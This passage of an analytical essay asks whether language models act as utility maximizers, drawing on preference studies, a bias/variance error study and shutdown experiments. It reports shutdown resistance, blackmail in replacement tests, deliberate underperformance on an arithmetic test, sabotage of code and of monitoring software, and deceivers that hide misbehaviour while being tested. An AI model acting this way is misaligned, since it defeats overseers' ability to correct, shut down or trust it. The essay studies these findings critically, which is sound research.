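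A perfect maximizer might also have produced equal work for high- and low-ranked outcomes. Let $p$ be the chance that the promise is genuine, $\Delta q$ the extra chance of winning that effort brings, and $c$ the cost of the effort to the agent. Trying harder pays if

$$p\,\Delta q\,\big(u_{\text{outcome}} - u_{\text{nothing}}\big) > c.$$

If effort has no disutility, an expected-utility maximizer does its best for any outcome it prefers to nothing, even if that outcome is only saving one cockroach. Equal effort for the two outcomes is therefore not, by itself, evidence against expected-utility maximization.

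Texts written after exhortation beat texts written under the ordinary prompt in about 77% of decided contests, so the models could write better than they usually did. Yet when a highly ranked outcome was at stake, they wrote no better than under the ordinary prompt. A maximizer that wanted the outcome, believed the promise and didn't much mind the effort would have used its spare ability.

A defender can question whether the models believed the promise. If a model has learned to treat such offers as fiction, its $p$ is near zero, and the formula predicts no extra effort however much the model cares. The result with harmful causes weakens this reply, because the models did write worse when the promised consequence was bad. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have reacted to the harmful content itself, as they do when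 they refuse a request, without estimating the consequences of winning.

Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. If the preferred outcomes had not been attractive enough, larger gaps in utility should have produced larger effects. The pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the win rates in between rose and fell without a trend, and a regression found no significant relationship. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help, and neither did the prospect of saving 1,000 lives. Tests on mathematics, programming and factual questions, where an answer is right or wrong, also showed no reliable advantage.

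Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences of this kind are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for the exchange rates between nationalities, if they affect only answers to hypothetical questions. The evidence is weaker for AI systems in general, because Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the strongest models available, for reasons of cost, and each task was a single piece of writing. They also cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance but did predict the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused. Biased advice can do harm even if the model giving it doesn't want anything.

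### Why a good fit can leave the agent untested

The maximizer model claims that a single function describes how the agent ranks outcomes, and that this ranking determines what the agent does. The first claim can be true without the second. A film critic could rank 500 films with perfect consistency and make no effort to see any of them. Held-out accuracy tests the first claim, but the predictions about shutdown and power depend on the second.

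Mazeika and colleagues tried to connect fitted utilities to behavior. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also trained linear readouts to predict the utilities from the networks' internal activations, and these were more accurate in larger models. But the painting question is still a question about preferences, only without lettered answer choices. And the readouts show only that the network contains information about the utilities, as it does about many facts that don't lead the model to do anything.

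A model that only imitates people would also give consistent answers. Its training text contains wide agreement that saving more lives is better and that an asteroid strike is bad, so a good imitator should learn a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. They also told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same parameters produced very different rankings depending on one line of the prompt. An assistant's default ranking may likewise belong to the character that developers trained it to play, and whether that character acts on its ranking also depends on the training.

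To tell whether a language model is a maximizer or an imitator, a test must look at behaviour that the two hypotheses predict differently. Both predict consistent answers to hypothetical choices, so that consistency can't distinguish them. They differ on whether the model will put extra effort into getting an outcome it prefers, and the maximizer hypothesis did badly on that test.

### Which distortions are mild, severe or unmeasured

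| What the maximizer model assumes | Size of the distortion in current measurements |
|---|---|
| Rankings contain no cycles | Mild for larger models and clearly described options, worse in some moral and factual comparisons |
| Gambles go by expected utility | Mild for small, explicit gambles, especially when the model reasons first |
| Order and irrelevant options don't matter | Severe for close choices, mild for clear ones |
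| There is one ranking | Severe for some models and tasks, undetectable for others |
| The ranking survives a change of context | Mild for irrelevant text, severe under emotional prompts |
| The agent acts to bring about what it ranks highest | Severe in the effort experiments |
| All of this holds over long tasks with real consequences | Unmeasured |

The entry on context covers only a narrow range of contexts. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions inside long records of programming work and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. An agent that works for days will also read text that bears on its preferences, including complaints from users and its own earlier reasoning. None of these studies tracked one agent's preferences through such a task.

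A utility function that predicts single choices well can still predict long sequences poorly. If it predicted each of 100 choices with 94.4% accuracy, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole sequence right only about 0.3% of the time. The agent may still stay near the predicted path if the errors are about close calls, but not if one of them is about whether it will override a safeguard. The outcomes in these experiments, such as countries gaining or losing lives and portfolios paying out, were also hypothetical, so the models had no consequences from which to learn that their answers mattered.

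Forced choices also leave completeness almost untested. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of it, and Buchanan and Foster count a model as complete if it answers with one of the listed letters. A model with no view about many pairs could score well on both. Thornley's test for telling indifference from a preferential gap would work here. Researchers could take the pairs on which a model answers "A" in either order and improve one option slightly. If the model is indifferent, it should now pick the improved option in both positions. If it keeps answering "A", it may have a gap, or its position bias may be stronger than the improvement. Larger improvements would help distinguish these. Researchers could also use the test to compare an immediate shutdown with a later one, where a gap would remove the agent's reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

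## Do the failures of real AI agents look like those of a utility maximizer?

Studies of elicited preferences show what language models choose when offered options, but the maximizer model also predicts how agents fail. If a capable agent has the wrong goal, its failures should consistently favor that goal. Bostrom's agent that calculates digits of pi would sacrifice people whenever that yielded more digits, but never for paperclips. An agent without a settled goal could do as much damage in a single failure, but its failures wouldn't consistently advance any one goal.

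### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this prediction on language models. They gave each model the same tasks many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, to 1, when its average result is right and all of the error comes from variance.

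Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model several times and comparing the copies. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied only the random sampling of tokens and, for some tasks, the worked examples in the prompt. They therefore measured how much a single trained model's behavior varies between runs.

To see how the measure works, suppose that an agent does a job 100 times. Let $p_k$ be the share of attempts that end in result $k$, and $p_c$ the share that end in the correct result. If we measure distance by squared differences, then

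$$\text{Bias}^2 = (1-p_c)^2 + \sum_{k \neq c} p_k^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

| What the agent does in 100 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong result every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| The right result 50 times, the same wrong one 50 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The right result 90 times, the same wrong one 10 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
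| The right result 90 times, ten different wrong ones once each | 0.011 | 0.189 | 95% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used another distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probability distributions, but they report that the squared version gives qualitatively similar results.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Two of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, GPQA for scientific reasoning and MMLU for general knowledge. In SWE-bench, agents repaired real software, and the researchers recorded which automatic checks each repair passed. The models also answered questions about safety, such as how they regard being disconnected. The researchers sampled at least 30 answers to each question unless they note otherwise.

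When the models answered safety questions in their own words, there was no correct answer to measure bias against. So the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how much these lists varied.

In a last experiment, the researchers trained small networks themselves so that they could fix the goal. They wrote a program that moves down a bowl-shaped mathematical surface in steps of equal length. The surface curves about fifty times more sharply in one direction than in another. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the program's next step from its current position, written out in digits. Finally, each network ran on its own, starting every step from the position its last prediction had produced. Bias and variance are both easy to measure because the right result is the lowest point of the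 bowl.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting where they could measure it. The scatter in the free-form safety answers rose too. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on almost every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed attitude to shutdown.

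Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check, the researchers split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Critics have pointed out that this doesn't establish causation. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can support. If so, longer reasoning would go with more varied answers for any model.

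A maximizer with a wrong goal should produce the opposite trend, at least if its errors add up. Suppose each step moves an agent 0.1 units in a wrong direction and adds random error with a standard deviation of 1. After $n$ steps, the squared bias is $0.01n^2$ and the variance is $n$. Variance makes up 91% of the error after 10 steps but only 9% after 1,000, because the steady error accumulates while the random errors partly cancel. Hägele and colleagues found that the share of variance grew with length. Their models evidently weren't drifting towards some other goal as they worked, though a model has little opportunity to do that while answering a physics question.

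The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. In the walking experiment, larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. They learned where the bottom of the bowl was sooner than they learned to walk there reliably.

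Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their summary page gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for badly chosen training goals. If developers reward the wrong thing, both kinds of error, measured against that reward, can fall to zero while the system gets better at doing something nobody wanted. They believe their own tasks had no serious flaw of this sort, so the experiments can't show how common such flaws are.

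### Inconsistent answers and inconsistent goals

A student who guesses differently each time on a physics problem still wants to get it right. The guesses vary because the student doesn't know the answer, and most of the tasks in the study are of this type. The evidence from the walking networks has the same limitation. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon after the paper, argues that the small networks ended up in the wrong place because they lacked ability, which is little evidence about whether a superhuman system would have a wrong aim.

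The critique also objects to the name. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0 on error-incoherence, while a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores very high, although it hardly ever fails. The measure doesn't track coherence in the decision theorist's sense either. An agent that falls for the same money pump on every attempt violates transitivity but scores 0. A skilled poker player bluffs at random to stay unpredictable, and any measure that treats one line of play as correct would count some of that skill as noise.

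One of the researchers replied to the critique, agreeing that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. He suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the researchers later revised their summary.

For safety, the measure's most serious weakness is that it barely separates repeated failures from varied ones when failures are rare. In the example above, the agent that fails ten times in the same way scores 90%, and the agent that fails in ten different ways scores 95%. The correct attempts dominate the average, so nearly every failure counts as variance. An agent that sabotaged one job in a hundred, always for the same purpose, would have an error-incoherence of about 99%. Defenders of the measure say that a deceptive agent would show up as bias because it consistently aims at an outcome that people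 don't want. This is right if it acts on that aim most of the time. But a careful deceiver would wait for good opportunities, and it would look competent and friendly while researchers were testing it.

Averaging several answers also lowers error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. A system that checks its work by comparing several attempts will therefore make fewer erratic mistakes but keep its systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent often can't undo an action and try again. This is true of sending an email but less so of writing a program, where an agent can test several drafts before anyone uses one.

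The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent ones tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter on the critique agreed that a large company is less coherent than it was with ten employees, but added that this is no comfort to anyone in its way. Large organizations still get much of what they want, even though they waste effort and contradict themselves.

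### Does behaviour approach the ideal as capability grows?

Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even as the variance falls. A rise therefore need not violate Laymon's condition, which says that a system's behaviour approaches the ideal as the system does. Suppose a small network has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.16, and a large one has 0.01 and 0.04. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but total error falls from 0.32 to 0.05, and the large network is much closer to a perfect optimizer in both bias and variance. The walking experiment seems to be like this, since larger networks had lower bias and variance losses.

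On a fixed task, then, the evidence is compatible with Laymon's condition. But it supports convergence on the goal the researchers chose, while the classic argument about AI risk concerns convergence on a wrong one. One commenter on the critique argued that if models became good general optimizers before they acquired the right target, their errors should be mostly bias. Networks that learn the target first are weak evidence against that order, because they copied a program whose target was the same in every example, and a chatbot's training has no target that consistent.

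People also give models longer jobs as the models improve, and Hägele and colleagues expect the failures on those jobs to be more erratic. Customers favour agents that finish such jobs, so competition pushes developers to reduce total error. Customers care less about whether the remaining errors are mostly bias or mostly variance than about how many there are, so competition gives no strong reason to expect either.

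Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025. Repeating the measurements on the much more capable agents of 2026 would show whether the trend with length still holds now that agents are better at long tasks.

### Models that avoided being shut down

Errors on exam questions are at best indirect evidence about the classic predictions, but shutdown experiments test one of them more directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

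OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when given a clearer instruction that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

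The most capable models resisted shutdown most, which seems to show that models act more like utility maximizers as they become more capable. But the measure combines inclination with skill, because a model counted as resisting only if it got around the shutdown. A weaker model that tried and failed would have counted as compliant.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment to find the cause. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports 1,000 episodes for each version of the instructions with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to save its work first.

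| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Notice arrives mid-task, with no earlier warning | 7% |
| User has said that a shutdown may come and to allow it | 84% |
| User has also said that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Notice arrives after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

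The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each. Palisade's clarified wording worked less well in the same set-up. When Gemini didn't comply, it often treated the notice as part of the puzzle in its written reasoning. In the version where the user had warned it, Gemini considered whether dealing with the shutdown was the real test in 89% of the cases where it failed to comply. One member of the team compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that she is supposed to get it anyway.

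Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Schlatter's study: nothing harmful was at stake, it was a single study of a single task, most of the trouble came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the effect elsewhere. The third reason holds only when the user has asked the model to comply with shutdown. Without that request, which an operator could realistically forget to make, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

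### Was it self-preservation?

If the models valued their own survival for its own sake, they should have resisted after finishing the maths as well as before, and the threat of deletion should have made them resist more. Neither happened. The result can't rule out a weak preference, though. A preference that caused resistance in one episode in ten would almost certainly have been detected in 1,000 episodes, but one that caused it in one episode in 1,000 would have been missed about 37% of the time.

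Omohundro's argument, which treats survival as a means to other goals, fits better. His chess robot resists shutdown because it can't play while it is off. A model that wants to finish its maths has the same reason to stay on, but only until it has submitted the answers. In the discussion below the Google DeepMind report, one reader argued that this is the instrumental reasoning AI-safety researchers had warned about. He thought the model still reasoned this way when given clear instructions, but cared more about the instructions, for now. An AI system could also be dangerous without carrying a goal from one session to the next, because in each session it could work out that staying on serves whatever it is doing.

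A researcher who had worked on the report replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model sees that shutdown would keep it from completing its assigned task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself across situations. He thought the experiments showed at most the narrow kind. If people can set a model's goal in plain language, they can also tell it that allowing shutdown always takes priority.

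Both of them would have predicted the table above. They disagree about what longer training on long tasks will do, and a maths quiz can't test that. A third participant proposed a better experiment, which is to train a model to have a goal that conflicts with shutdown instead of stating the goal in the prompt. One of the report's researchers expected such a model to resist more strongly. If it still complied whenever the user clearly asked, there would be much better support for the hope of controlling these systems by instruction.

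Task completion and ambiguity are also hard to separate here. A model may resist shutdown because it puts the maths ahead of what it understands the user to want, or because it can't tell which of two instructions comes first. Telling it that shutdown comes first changes its behaviour either way, since this both changes the task and removes the ambiguity. Even the user's warning, which raised compliance from 7% to 84%, wasn't very ambiguous. A reader compared it to telling someone about to take a quiz that if anybody comes for their pen, they should let them take it, after which it would still be odd to hide the pen.

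### Blackmail and stories about AI

In tests that Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails implying that somebody planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers designed the scenario to leave only two real options, blackmail or going offline, and Anthropic wrote in its safety report that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in a related set of tests.

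This looks more like the classic prediction than the maths quiz does, because the model does something plainly wrong to keep running and no user's unfinished problem is at stake in the same way. Anthropic came to favour imitation as the explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's belief that the original source was internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." A scenario with a doomed AI, a secret and a deadline resembles many stories, and a network trained to continue text would have learned how such stories go.

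Anthropic states this as a belief, and a resemblance between a test and a story doesn't prove it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, changing only the material about AI systems in the training text, and concluded that such text can cause both aligned and misaligned behaviour. These models are small, so the work shows that the mechanism exists but not that it caused Opus 4's blackmail.

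Imitation and goal pursuit can also produce the same behaviour. A model that imitates a character who schemes to survive will scheme, and its threats matter just as much to the person who receives them. The difference matters for fixing the behaviour, because an imitator should behave better if its training text or its idea of its own character changes. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in these tests. Training on examples of good behaviour wasn't enough, and the company had more success teaching the models why the bad behaviour was wrong. That fits a change of character, but it would also fit a model that had learned to recognize this kind of test, so a perfect score on a published scenario is weaker evidence than the same score on a new one.

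### Unauthorized actions by agents in 2026

Newer agents work for longer and have more ways to overstep their instructions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. These behaviours don't obviously serve one goal. Assisting a fraud and coaching a whistleblower usually have opposing effects, and neither obviously gives the model resources or protects it from shutdown. A defender of the idealization could reply that different models have different goals, or that some single goal explains every case. The second reply can't be tested unless the defender names the goal before seeing the next case.

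A list of failures also doesn't show how often agents fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports the criticism that researchers find concerning behaviour by deliberately searching for it, so its frequency in ordinary use remains unclear. It reports a second criticism, that much of the behaviour also has innocent explanations.

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes a hypothetical developer that catches a capable model putting a security flaw into the software that monitors it. The flaw looks the same whatever the model's motive, but what the developer should do next depends on that motive. If the model was confused, or thought somebody had asked for the flaw, better instructions may be enough. If it meant to weaken the monitoring, the developer has a much bigger problem and probably can't trust the model's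 other work either.

When a real agent breaks a rule to finish its assigned job or to score well on an evaluation, its behavior fits a maximizer whose goal is the job. It fits at least as well with a habit that training rewarded, and it doesn't by itself show any interest in power after the job is over. Developers can read an agent's logs and written reasoning, so their accounts of its motives deserve attention. But developers also have reasons to prefer a reassuring account, and the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action. Outside investigators with access to the same records help more with the developers' possible bias than with the limits of the written reasoning.

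### When rival explanations predict the same behaviour

In one of the motive studies, researchers told the model DeepSeek R1 that it would lose some of its abilities and miss deployment if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. It could have scored close to 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of attempts. A maximizer that wanted to protect itself would do the same. But in its reasoning, R1 often quoted a line about determining whether it could be deployed and concluded that the user wanted a low score. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to make the user's intention clearer but kept the policy about consequences, the share of low scores fell from 60.5% to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to 0% for o3.

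Before the rewrite, the low scores fitted self-preservation very well. They couldn't confirm it, because a misunderstanding predicted them equally well. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable on the first:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two explanations and $E$ is the behaviour. If each explanation makes resistance 90% likely, observing it doesn't change the odds between them. It does count against any explanation on which models never resist. The experiments therefore show that capable models can and sometimes will work around a shutdown, but not that a stable goal is the reason.

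Omohundro predicted resistance to shutdown in 2008, while the explanation based on ambiguous prompts came only after the results. Scientists often give more weight to a prediction made in advance, because nobody could have fitted it to the data. Omohundro's prediction may deserve less of that extra weight as support for the maximizer model, because language models learn from text that includes decades of argument and fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off, so the forecast may have helped to produce the behavior it predicted.

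*Model Incrimination*, a study of six environments in which models behave badly, holds that behaviour alone is not enough to establish misalignment. It proposes possible causes and then tests them. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a companion report, calls careful changes to the prompt or the environment by far the best way to test a proposed cause, but cautions that researchers need to know what each change actually altered. In the arithmetic test, the prompts that clarified the user's wishes also marked the consequences as a note for developers or moved them into a list of past changes. This could have made the model take the consequences less seriously.

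| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Survival valued for its own sake | Resistance continues after the task ends and under clear instructions |
| Survival as a means to the assigned task | Resistance stops if somebody else will certainly finish the task |
| Unclear instructions | Resistance stops once the priority is clear, even if the task then fails |
| Imitation of stories | Resistance falls when the scene looks less like fiction, or after different training text |
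| One stable goal of the model's own | Unauthorized actions in unrelated tasks serve the same end, and the model gives up something for it |

The bottom row describes the agent in the classic arguments, and the published shutdown experiments hardly test for such an agent. Researchers could do so by giving an agent many unrelated jobs, with an occasional chance to gain access or money that the current job doesn't need. A maximizer with a long-term goal should take these chances when it expects to get away with it, even if it does the job slightly worse as a result. An agent that only wants to finish the job should ignore them, and one that overreaches by accident should do so about as often whether or not the gain is useful.

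They would then have to look at the failures separately from the successes. If an agent oversteps in 20 runs out of 2,000, its error-incoherence is close to 100% whatever goal it was pursuing. They would need to check whether those 20 runs share a purpose, and whether a prediction based on that purpose, written down beforehand, also fits the next 20 oversteps.
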